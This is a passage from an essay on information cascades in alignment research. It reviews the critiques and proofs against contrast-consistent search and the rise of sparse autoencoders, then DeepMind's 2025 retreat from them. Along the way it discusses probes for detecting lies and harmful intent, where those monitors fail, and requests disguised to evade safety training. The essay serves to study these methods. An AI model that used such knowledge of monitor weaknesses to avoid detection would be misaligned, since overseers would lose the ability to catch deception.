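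In the retraction data, new work on the affected topics fell by about a quarter, while citations of the older papers on those topics fell by only about 6 percent. Someone who looked only at citations after a setback could easily conclude that a topic was healthy even as researchers who might have worked on it chose other topics.

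## Contrast-consistent search and its critics

Alignment research had a smaller reversal before the one over sparse autoencoders. In December 2022, researchers at Berkeley and Peking University proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find out what a language model "knows" without labelled answers. A year later, a team at Google DeepMind proved that the principle behind CCS doesn't single out knowledge, and a proof is much harder to dispute than a failed replication.

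### Finding answers without an answer key

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) start with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" They write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's internal activity for both versions. Exactly one version is true. The most obvious difference between them is the last word, so the researchers subtract the average activity of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. They hope the main difference left within each pair is which version is true.

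They then train a linear probe, but without telling it any answers. The probe gives a probability $p^+$ that the "Yes" version is true and a probability $p^-$ that the "No" version is true. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would also make this term zero, so the second term penalizes a pair unless at least one of its probabilities is close to zero. If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it outputs 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

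The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true", so a probe that gets every question wrong can have the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and kept the more accurate one, so they used the correct answers for this last step.

They tested CCS on ten datasets and six models, but left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on most of the same datasets.

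| Method | Uses labelled answers in training? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | No | 62.8% |
| Asking directly, with "yes" and "no" answers balanced | No | 67.2% |
| Direction of greatest variation between paired versions | No | 70.1% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Supervised probe | Yes | 83.7% |

CCS beat the better way of asking the model by four percentage points but was more than twelve points behind a probe trained on the answers. Most of the gain came from one model, T5, on which CCS was almost 13 points better. On the other four models, the average gain was less than two points.

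People can train a model to give answers that they judge to be true, but this stops working when the model has knowledge that they can't check. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues named the problem of getting at such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". Besides its accuracy, contrast-consistent search was appealing because it needs no human judgements, so it might work equally well on questions that no human can answer. *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*, a project from a training programme for alignment researchers, calls the idea "unsupervised mind reading", and EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a research project that builds on it.

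In one experiment, contrast-consistent search (CCS) seemed to find the right answers even when a model was misled into giving wrong ones. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, which lowered the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS stayed at 83.8 percent. However, the wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, so their results were a weak test of CCS. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the prefix may have confused the model rather than misled it. Burns and colleagues said they hadn't tested CCS on models that actively lie.

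### A year of warnings

Robert Huben published reservations the same month. He suggested that a model able to play many roles might contain many truth-like features. Burns had hoped there would be only a few, so that researchers could list them and work out which one reflected the model's own beliefs.

In March, Roger (2023) tested that hope in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. After finding one CCS probe, Roger trained another without letting it use the same direction in the model's activity, and repeated this until he had twenty. The later probes were nearly as accurate as the first. On UnifiedQA, ruling out the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92 to 91 percent.

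Roger also tested probes with random weights and no training, which averaged 75 percent accuracy on some easier datasets. Scoring uses the better of two readings of a probe's output, so a probe that is right 30 percent of the time counts as right 70 percent of the time, and 50 percent is the wrong baseline. On new questions, the trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than the 0.2 a probe would get by answering 0.4 to every question. They often gave the right answer while breaking the consistency rule that was supposed to explain their success.

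Burns welcomed the experiments and agreed with most of the results, but disputed some of the interpretation. Going from 75 to 95 percent accuracy cuts errors fivefold, a large improvement over a random probe. Burns also said the paper had never claimed to find a unique direction, and twenty directions would be effectively equivalent if they sorted statements roughly the same way. This is a fair reply about current accuracy, but it doesn't help much with questions beyond human knowledge, where nobody could check whether the directions still agreed.

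In May, Scott Emmons pointed out that the consistency rule might hardly matter. The original paper had also tried principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction along which data vary most, on the differences between paired versions. It was only about one point less accurate than CCS. That summer, Levinstein and Herrmann reported that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. In August, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed that the method could fail when the training questions didn't have a balanced mix of answers. Burns and colleagues had balanced theirs, which requires knowing the answers.

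### The proof and the planted words

In the DeepMind paper *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (December 2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly.

For example, a probe could depend only on whether a question contains the letter z. If there is a z, the probe gives the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0. Otherwise, it does the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to one, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is always zero, so the second term is zero too. This is the lowest possible loss, but the probe answers "No" to "Are cats mammals?" because the question has no z.

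A second theorem covers probes that output probabilities between zero and one. A probe's answers to any set of questions can be reversed by subtracting both probabilities for each question from one, so that a pair of 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. This doesn't change the loss, provided that the second term treats probabilities near one in the same way as those near zero, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues make to the original formula. The loss therefore gives no reason to prefer true answers to any other set of answers.

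Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that these misleading probes exist, not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. A linear probe may be unable to detect a z, for instance. CCS could still work if truth were the easiest property for it to find.

Farquhar and colleagues tested that possibility with prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the rest. CCS did well on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, when the prompts didn't contain these words. Adding them reduced its accuracy on the reviews to 50 percent, the same as guessing, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both versions of a pair the same probability and have a high loss. To get a low loss, the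 probe has to respond to the combination of the planted word and the answer, as in the proof. Apparently a linear probe can detect that combination in the model's activity.

Real datasets don't have "Banana" at the end of half their questions, so the second test was more natural. The prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third test, Alice gave wrong answers about companies, because she disliked capitalism, and right answers about everything else. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer on companies, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes in the second test may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer, so these results don't quite show that the probes detected her beliefs.

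The prompt affected the probes' accuracy even without a planted distraction. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the probes were more accurate when Chinchilla's prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. If the probes had been detecting the model's knowledge, this instruction shouldn't have changed their accuracy.

The DeepMind team had been keen to use CCS and had spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector with it. By the end, they thought it more than 95 percent likely that CCS wouldn't directly help to carry out an alignment strategy. For the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency, they put the likelihood at 70 percent. Their main worry about that family was that a capable model will also represent the beliefs of many other people, which can be just as consistent as its own.

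### Did people lose interest?

The data on popularity are too thin to support a confident conclusion. In December 2023, a forum moderator knew of dozens of people who had wanted to start research in this direction over the previous year or two, but nobody seems to have counted how many started or how many stopped.

The easily found works that are wholly or largely about CCS include seven from 2023, one from 2024 and two from 2025. These ten works are not a complete count, so the apparent rise and fall may not be real. Five of the seven from 2023 mainly point out problems. The other two, *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang and *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* by Fry, Fallows and colleagues, try to improve CCS. Forum links are no better a guide, because most forum posts attract fewer links as they age. The list of later posts and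 comments that link to Roger's critique has seven entries from 2023, six from 2024 and one from January 2025. Citations would have the same weakness as in psychology, because critics and people who use a method as a baseline cite it too.

Researchers continued to modify and use the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes repairing it by grouping similar pairs and normalizing each group separately, which should remove distractions like Alice's opinion. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (November 2025) based new measurements on CCS. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false statements in model outputs, includes it among the detectors.

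The most informative revival is *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025), which tested the loss by removing each term in turn. On five datasets where CCS worked well, removing the consistency term lowered accuracy by at most six points. Removing the other term lowered accuracy from 87–100 percent to 60–70 percent. This other term rewards large scores, which pushes the probe towards directions in which the model's activity varies a lot. That would help explain why the probe can pick up a prominent planted word instead of the truth. Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to that variation, which gives similar accuracy without depending on random starting weights.

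*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) kept the goal but changed the method. Its procedure searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It scored 77 percent on school maths problems, compared with 67 percent for CCS, and 91 percent on the questions about misconceptions, compared with 63 percent for CCS. The CCS figures were the best from any layer of the model, so the comparison, if anything, favoured CCS.

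The newer methods share some of the old weaknesses, though. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS alongside several alternatives, and found none that worked reliably when something else in the data was more prominent than truth. When the task was to judge whether political statements were accurate, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Canavan and colleagues also warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people most need these methods where they have no answers to check against. (Roger, who had criticized CCS in 2023, is one of the co-authors.)

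Researchers are still some way from the original goal. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, none of them CCS, and concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### What the checklist makes of it

Even if many people did drop CCS after December 2023, that would not show that its popularity was fragile. Weak news can break a cascade, but a correct proof is the strongest possible public signal, and on the point it proves, it should persuade even a group that has pooled all its evidence. Anyone who had adopted CCS because they thought its loss could identify the truth had a good reason to stop, whether they got that idea from the paper or by copying colleagues. The proof doesn't cover the method's accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, but the experiments with planted distractions give a separate reason for doubt.

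The early enthusiasm looks a little more like a cascade, since it rested largely on one paper. Emmons kept hearing other researchers credit the consistency rule for the results, even though the paper's figures suggested that the rule added very little. They may have been repeating one another, or they may have got the idea from the paper's abstract, in which case they were responding to a shared public signal, as the buyers of oat bran probably were. At least one researcher had expected the method to fail and changed their mind because of the positive results, which is ordinary learning from evidence.

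The weaker warnings before the proof would be a better test. If CCS had been in a fragile cascade, Huben's reservations or Roger's random probes might have been enough to make people rely on their own judgement again. Several researchers ran and published their own tests in 2023, but there is no record of whether they had previously set aside their own doubts. Since the proof, some researchers have repaired CCS, others have replaced it and others have kept it as a baseline. One would expect this variety if people had read the evidence and disagreed about what was worth saving.

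## How sparse autoencoders became popular, 2022–2024

Enthusiasm for CCS rested largely on one paper. By the end of 2024, a series of papers supported sparse autoencoders, including work from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the case for them looked much stronger. Its actual strength depended on how many of those papers were independent signals.

### A result on artificial data

The idea of using sparse autoencoders on language models grew out of *Toy Models of Superposition*, which proposed either training networks without superposition or untangling them afterwards. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, of the AI company Conjecture, tried a simple way of untangling in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial network activity by adding up a few directions at a time from a list that had twice as many directions as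 the activity had dimensions. Because they knew the list, they could check whether an autoencoder recovered it. It did so over a fairly wide range of sparsity penalties, which slightly surprised them.

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model, so the team used indirect checks, such as whether autoencoders of different sizes learned the same directions. On a small six-layer model, they often learned quite different ones. There was also tentative evidence that extracting all the concepts could take more compute than training the model. The team published these interim results quickly so that others could start work.

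This was a good signal that the method worked on data built to suit it, but it revealed hardly anything about language models. Sharkey later called the language-model results underwhelming and suspected that too little training was the cause. He also regretted a very rough estimate that a model with only 256 numbers per word might hold over 100,000 concepts, because many people seemed to have read too much into it.

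### Two papers in the autumn of 2023

By June 2023, at least three others, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, had repeated the artificial-data experiment. The next question was whether the latents of a real model meant anything.

Cunningham and colleagues scored the latents automatically. A language model labelled each latent, then a model used only the label to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. In the early layers, the latents scored much better on average than random directions and directions found by two older statistical methods. By layer 4, one of the older methods scored about as well, and in the final layer the latents' advantage had almost disappeared.

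They also tested whether latents could pinpoint what the model uses to identify the recipient in a sentence about two people. Editing a few latents changed the model's answer more efficiently than editing directions found by principal component analysis. This tested whether latents were useful, but only on one task and against one alternative.

In October, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) split the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer model into 4,096 latents. One author scored samples of activity for readability without knowing whether each came from a latent or a neuron. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where anything above 8 counted as quite readable. Replacing the original activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79 percent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. When the researchers forced a latent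 to a high value, the model's text changed to match the latent's description, which is better evidence for the description than a readable label alone.

"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) found no single satisfactory measure of success, but it included a useful control, an autoencoder trained on the same network with its weights shuffled. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single word, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. This suggested that the readable latents from the original network reflected something it had learned.

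*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found broadly similar automated quality scores for trained and random networks. Both results can be right, since people may notice a difference that the scores miss. But the later result makes the scores weaker evidence, and researchers needed them once there were too many latents for anyone to read.

### Bigger models and better reconstructions

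The obvious objection to the 2023 papers was that they studied tiny models. Anthropic made scaling up a major priority, and in May 2024 *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company was then selling. The largest autoencoder had 34 million latents, but 65 percent of them were "dead", meaning that they never switched on in a sample of ten million words or word fragments. In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 latents were active at a time on average, and the reconstructions captured at least 65 percent of the variation in the model's activity.

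One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others were linked to deception, flattery and security holes in code, and amplifying them changed what the model wrote. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of such latents, and said they had no rigorous way to check whether the latents faithfully captured the model's computations.

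The next month, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described an autoencoder with 16 million latents trained on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its design directly set how many latents were active at once, and few latents stopped activating altogether. The paper also proposed new measures of autoencoder quality, including how well the latents recover concepts researchers expect to find.

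Google DeepMind worked on a flaw in the sparsity penalty, which makes autoencoders undershoot the values they reconstruct. For example, if an autoencoder has to reconstruct the number 2 and its penalty equals its output $x$, its total loss is $(2-x)^2 + x$, which is lowest at $x = 1.5$. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the decision to switch a latent on from the estimate of its strength, and penalized only the first. The new design needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

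It was less clear whether the new design made the latents easier to understand. In a blind comparison, raters scored latents 0 for unreadable, 1 for maybe and 2 for readable. The new design scored 0.13 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noted that there was "no consensus" on how to assess whether latents were useful for practical tasks, and used readability as a proxy.

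In 2024, DeepMind also released Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders for its open model Gemma 2. The release gave other researchers a tool but was not in itself evidence that the method worked.

### How many signals was that?

| Work | Main comparison | Ties to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Known answers in artificial data | A response to *Toy Models of Superposition* |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Random directions and older statistical methods | Sharkey supervised the project |
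| Bricken and colleagues | Neurons, and a network with shuffled weights | Bricken had commented on Conjecture's report |
| Templeton and colleagues | Neurons | Same company and many of the same authors, joined by Cunningham |
| Gao and colleagues | Other autoencoder designs | A different company and model |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Older autoencoders | A different company, improving on Anthropic's design |

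The two 2023 papers come closest to independent signals. The teams knew of each other's work but used different models and scoring methods. Anthropic also had its own reasons for choosing the method, because it had tried to train networks without superposition and found that single neurons still responded to unrelated things. Sharkey guessed that Conjecture's report had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. If so, others would soon have done the same work anyway.

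The 2024 papers also added information, because nobody had known whether the method would work on a large model. Researchers who had seen all this evidence were better informed than the thousandth follower in the 1992 model, who can draw on at most two people's signals.

Most of the evidence, however, was that autoencoders produce readable latents or accurate reconstructions, and neither makes them better than a simpler tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of useful methods give readable latents, as do 70 percent of methods that aren't useful. Each readable result then multiplies the odds that the method is useful by 9/7, so five independent results would raise even odds to about 3.5 to 1. If comparisons with a good baseline were right 80 percent of the time, a single unfavourable one would divide those odds by four, leaving them slightly below even.

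Few studies had compared autoencoders with other methods on practical tasks. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues listed three cases in which autoencoders had helped with such a task. Marks and colleagues had used autoencoder latents to remove bias from a classifier, Smith and Brinkmann had used them to find flaws in a model of human preferences, and Karvonen and colleagues had used them to stop a model from writing a particular kind of code. Each study examined one example in detail, and the quality of the baselines varied. By contrast, Chaudhary and Geiger had found that neurons worked better than latents for separating geographic facts, and Farrell and colleagues had found that other methods worked better for removing knowledge of biological weapons.

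If each of these results were an independent signal with 70 percent accuracy, three favourable results and two unfavourable ones would put the odds at 2.33 to 1, the same as one person's favourable private signal. Kantamneni and colleagues also mention a positive result from 2024 on probes built from latents, and including it would raise the odds to 5.4 to 1, the same as two favourable signals. This estimate is crude, since the studies differed in quality and the list may be incomplete, but it suggests that the public evidence on usefulness was about as thin as the evidence behind a textbook cascade.

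The commitments of three leading companies were only partly independent, though a newcomer might also have taken them as three separate signs of confidence. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in a progress update that its two main goals were scaling up sparse autoencoders and studying their basic science. Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired the format, and several of the experiments tested Anthropic's suggestions. But DeepMind's team was running its own experiments, which a pure follower in a cascade would have no reason to do.

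### Doubts before 2025

Some contrary evidence was public from the start, including Conjecture's difficulties with a real model and Cunningham's weak results in later layers. DeepMind reported in an April 2024 update that one of Anthropic's remedies for dead latents did worse than the older method until the team modified it. DeepMind adopted only one of another batch of suggestions from Anthropic.

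Outsiders raised more basic problems. A March 2024 post that links to Conjecture's report discussed a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers know what to look for in such a network because they can see the board. According to the post's title, autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features. Another post from about the same time called the errors in autoencoders' reconstructions pathological.

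Other evidence stayed private for a while. In a retrospective on the report, Sharkey listed several unsolved problems, including the undershooting that DeepMind's design later addressed, and mentioned that people had observed the undershooting "in private correspondence". This is a small example of researchers knowing something that newcomers couldn't see, but the fault was fixable and several people were already working on it.

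Kantamneni and colleagues found "surprisingly few negative results" on practical tasks. Researchers may have tested autoencoders on such tasks, got poor results and not reported them, perhaps because they blamed their own code. Or hardly anyone may have run such tests, since most papers judged autoencoders by their reconstructions. Either would have left newcomers poorly informed, but only the first would fit an information cascade, in which people follow the crowd despite their own contrary evidence. Nobody seems to have documented such cases from before 2025, so it is hard to confidently call the rise of sparse autoencoders a cascade.

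### Tools, mentors and jobs

The number of researchers working on sparse autoencoders certainly grew, but it is hard to say how fast, and there seems to be no published count. A 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues includes one study from 2023 and 18 from 2024. They warn that these figures don't measure growth, partly because they date each study by the version they cite. For instance, they date Cunningham's paper to 2024, although it first appeared in September 2023.

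Newcomers had good reasons to join, whatever they thought of the evidence. Cunningham's team shared its code. OpenAI released code, a program for viewing latents, and autoencoders already trained for open models. The website Neuronpedia let anyone enter a sentence and see which latents it activated. With Gemma Scope and a similar collection for Meta's Llama models, a student could skip training the autoencoders, which was the most expensive step. These are payoff externalities, since each release made the topic more attractive to the next person without showing that the method worked.

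Work on autoencoders could also lead to a research job. Cunningham did the 2023 work at the volunteer research group EleutherAI and the mentoring programme MATS, under Sharkey's supervision, and by May 2024 was an author on Anthropic's paper. Sharkey had moved to Apollo Research, which advertised for interpretability researchers in August 2023. Others could see these opportunities, though one career doesn't prove that people joined for the jobs.

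Researchers also had a convenient metric to improve, which was how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active latents. A better score was a clear result to publish. Showing that they understood the model better was much harder, and they had no agreed way to do it.

### Was it reasonable to join?

Working on sparse autoencoders was probably reasonable, at least for many people. The method was new and simple, and it found thousands of apparently readable concepts. If it had kept improving, it might have let researchers look for deception inside a model without knowing what form it would take. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that the best justification for the field's large investment had been the hope that autoencoders would transform the rest of interpretability.

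If success is valuable enough, many researchers may try a method without being influenced by one another. In the 1992 model, a good method is worth twice what it costs. If it were instead worth ten times the cost, it would be worth trying at any chance of success above 10 percent. With even starting odds, someone who received an unfavourable signal of 70 percent accuracy would still put the chance at 30 percent, so everyone should try the method, whatever their signal and whether or not anyone has tried it before. This would look like a cascade from outside, but nobody would be deferring to anybody, and the number of people trying the method would not show whether they expected to succeed.

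This argument is strongest for the first few teams. A hundredth team working on better reconstructions adds less and is more likely to duplicate someone else's work. If the teams wanted to find out whether the method was worth pursuing, they should also have compared it with linear probes early, because probes take little compute to train. Researchers outside the large companies had some excuse for the delay, since a fair test needed good autoencoders for a capable open model. When Kantamneni and colleagues later ran a broad comparison, they used Gemma Scope and its Llama counterpart, the free tools that had also made the topic easy to join.

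## Google DeepMind's decision of March 2025

The Google DeepMind team that released Gemma Scope also ran its own comparison, in which sparse autoencoders performed poorly. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published the results on a research forum and announced that the team would give basic research on the method lower priority. They shared the work as informal notes because they didn't think it would make a good paper. Without that option, some of this evidence might have stayed private.

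This was a clear change of direction for the Google DeepMind team, whose two main goals in April 2024 both concerned autoencoders. Smith and colleagues explain that they had put a lot of work into the method without knowing how well it worked. They reasoned that if autoencoders could ever help with a task as ambitious as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make some practical task easier.

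### Detecting harmful requests

The team wanted a task that it could measure objectively, that other people cared about and that seemed to suit autoencoders. It chose detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open language model. A request counted as harmful if the user wanted help doing harm, whether or not the model complied. Some harmful requests were disguised to get past the model's safety training, and some harmless ones contained alarming text.

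The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples came from different sources and used different disguises. These mattered most, because a monitor that detects only the disguises in its training data is nearly useless. Smith and colleagues expected autoencoders to help with these examples. A linear probe on the raw activity can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, but a probe limited to a few latents should have to rely on relevant concepts, such as danger or violence, and so handle unfamiliar requests better.

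The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes that combined about 20 latents fit the training data and worked on new requests of a familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

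The autoencoders might have been at a disadvantage because they had been trained on general text rather than conversations. The team therefore trained some of them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. Training new ones from scratch on chat data worked about as well, and several other variations made no clear difference.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoders' reconstructions lost some information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activity instead of the original, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar requests, a probe that had ranked about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order would now do so for about one pair in twenty.

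In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said that people would probably be more impressed by the linear probe's success than they should be. The probe detects that a user wants something harmful, not that the model does. People had also had little chance to design requests that would fool it, as they surely would if companies relied on such probes.

The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, whereas the harmless set included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and similar flaws before the main comparison. This made the comparison a little unfair to autoencoders, because the linear probe would presumably have learned the same false cues.

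### Probing, steering and unlearning

Kantamneni and colleagues had asked a similar question on a much larger scale in February 2025. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. For each task they tried five standard classification methods, picked the one that did best on held-back data, and scored it on fresh data. They then added probes built from latents to the options and repeated the process. If the latents helped, the final scores should have risen.

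With plenty of data, this procedure picked latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly, which was not very surprising because autoencoders lose information. More informative tests made the task harder by cutting the number of training examples, making one of the two answers rare, or mislabelling up to half of the examples. Latents did not improve the average score in any of these conditions. They also tended to do worse than an ordinary linear probe in eight tests where the new data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the sentences were in French.

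The same study cast doubt on the positive result from 2024 on probes built from latents. Anthropic researchers had taken each latent's highest value anywhere in the text and found that latents had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, latents beat ordinary probes on 19.6 percent of tasks, up from 2.2 percent. But the ordinary probes used only the end of each text. When they were given the whole text, the latents' share of wins fell to 8.7 percent. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't have Anthropic's data, so the original advantage may still have been real for Anthropic's task.

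In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for steering a model, which means pushing its output in a chosen direction. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents and used each method to work these concepts into two Gemma 2 models' answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any one of them is low. They also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text.

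| Method | Detection (guessing scores 0.5, perfect is 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
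| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Telling the model to mention the concept worked more than five times as well as steering with a latent. The detection result is weaker evidence against latents than it looks, because they did far better when the researchers chose them using labelled examples instead of relying on the automatically written labels. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels were at least partly responsible. Even so, well-chosen latents only matched a classifier that counts words. The linear probe did very well at detection but worse than latents at steering.

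Labels later turned out to matter for steering too. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents to topic tags that people had put on online forum posts, kept only the best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each. These latents steered almost as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting. The earlier steering result was therefore somewhat weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seemed in March 2025.

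The oldest of the three studies that the DeepMind team cited concerns unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They kept only the questions that the model got right whatever the order of the options, to be sure that it really knew the answers. They then looked for latents that were often active on biology texts and rarely on others, and forced them to a negative value whenever they switched on. (Setting a latent to zero had no noticeable effect.)

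Changing a single latent removed some of the knowledge and did little other damage. Removing more required changing ten or more latents, which harmed the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, more than an existing method based on retraining did. It seemed to harm the model's predictions of ordinary web text less than the retraining method did. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), published in the same month as DeepMind's announcement, reported a better result with a related technique.

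### What the team gave up

Smith and colleagues found their probing results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited the three studies on probing, steering and unlearning, as well as work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat latents at detecting deceptive behaviour. Nanda made the same point in an exchange on X, which Sam Marks of Anthropic copied into the comments under the post. Nanda's change of mind was "an aggregate" of several failures on practical tasks, the many faults found in autoencoders themselves, and the shortage of convincing successes. Autoencoders missed concepts, and their latents often failed to switch on when they should. Nanda thought that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find good uses for them.

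The team gave up research aimed at understanding and improving autoencoders, at least in the short term. It planned instead to study topics including how one version of a model differs from another, models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason step by step. Smith and colleagues also doubted that methods closely related to autoencoders would transform the field soon, and suspected that the field had invested too much in the whole approach.

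The team kept autoencoders as a tool, particularly for exploring a model's unexplained behaviour and for checking datasets. They said the method wasn't useless and that other people should still work on it, but advised them to spend less time on more accurate reconstructions from fewer latents and more on finding out why latents fail at practical tasks. The team was willing to return to this research if someone made real progress on the main faults or if they found an especially promising direction themselves.

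The change immediately affected the team's standards for its remaining autoencoder work. The same post describes a new training penalty that removes latents that are active too often. When a reader questioned the idea, a team member replied that they would probably have checked it more thoroughly if they had been continuing with autoencoders, but thought releasing it was better than not.

### Did the experiment test the right thing?

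Nanda argued that the experiment had tested two of the early hopes for autoencoders: that latents would represent concepts crisply and that together they would cover every concept. Marks disagreed, saying that even a perfect autoencoder, with a separate latent for every concept, might not produce better probes than the model's raw activations.

Suppose a model has clean latents for weapons, fraud, insults and two hundred other things that a harmful request might involve. A probe limited to 20 latents would miss most of them, but a linear probe could give some weight to them all. The limited probe would do worse even though nothing was wrong with the latents. Marks thought the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. If they don't, the result is disappointing for interpretability in general but is only weak evidence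 about autoencoders in particular.

Nanda replied that if autoencoders are justified by their practical value, they have to be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have accepted a close second, but thought the large gap suggested that they had failed to find the right concepts, either because the autoencoders were poor or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

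Smith and colleagues partly conceded the point in the post, saying they had become less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But Marks's objection doesn't apply to one of their tests, in which the probe on the reconstructed activity could use everything the autoencoder had captured, not just 20 latents. The real autoencoders lost information that mattered for unfamiliar requests, which a perfect one would have kept.

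Marks would have preferred a test in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. Marks and colleagues had done this in earlier work, removing bias from a classifier without labelled examples of the trait they wanted it to ignore. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to do well on the same task, and Marks accepted this as a reason for less confidence in the approach. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on a small scale, using a language model to pick out latents that looked irrelevant to a task and then dropping them from the probe. On two of the three tasks, this raised the score on altered data by 0.02 and 0.05, much less than altering the data had lowered it.

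Members of the DeepMind team disagreed about how much weight to give their own experiment. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on both the probing and the unlearning studies, had become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole. The team members had somewhat different reasons for what outsiders saw as one decision.

### How large was the shock?

The announcement came with several negative results, which were not fully independent of one another.

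| Study | Date | Link to the DeepMind team | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
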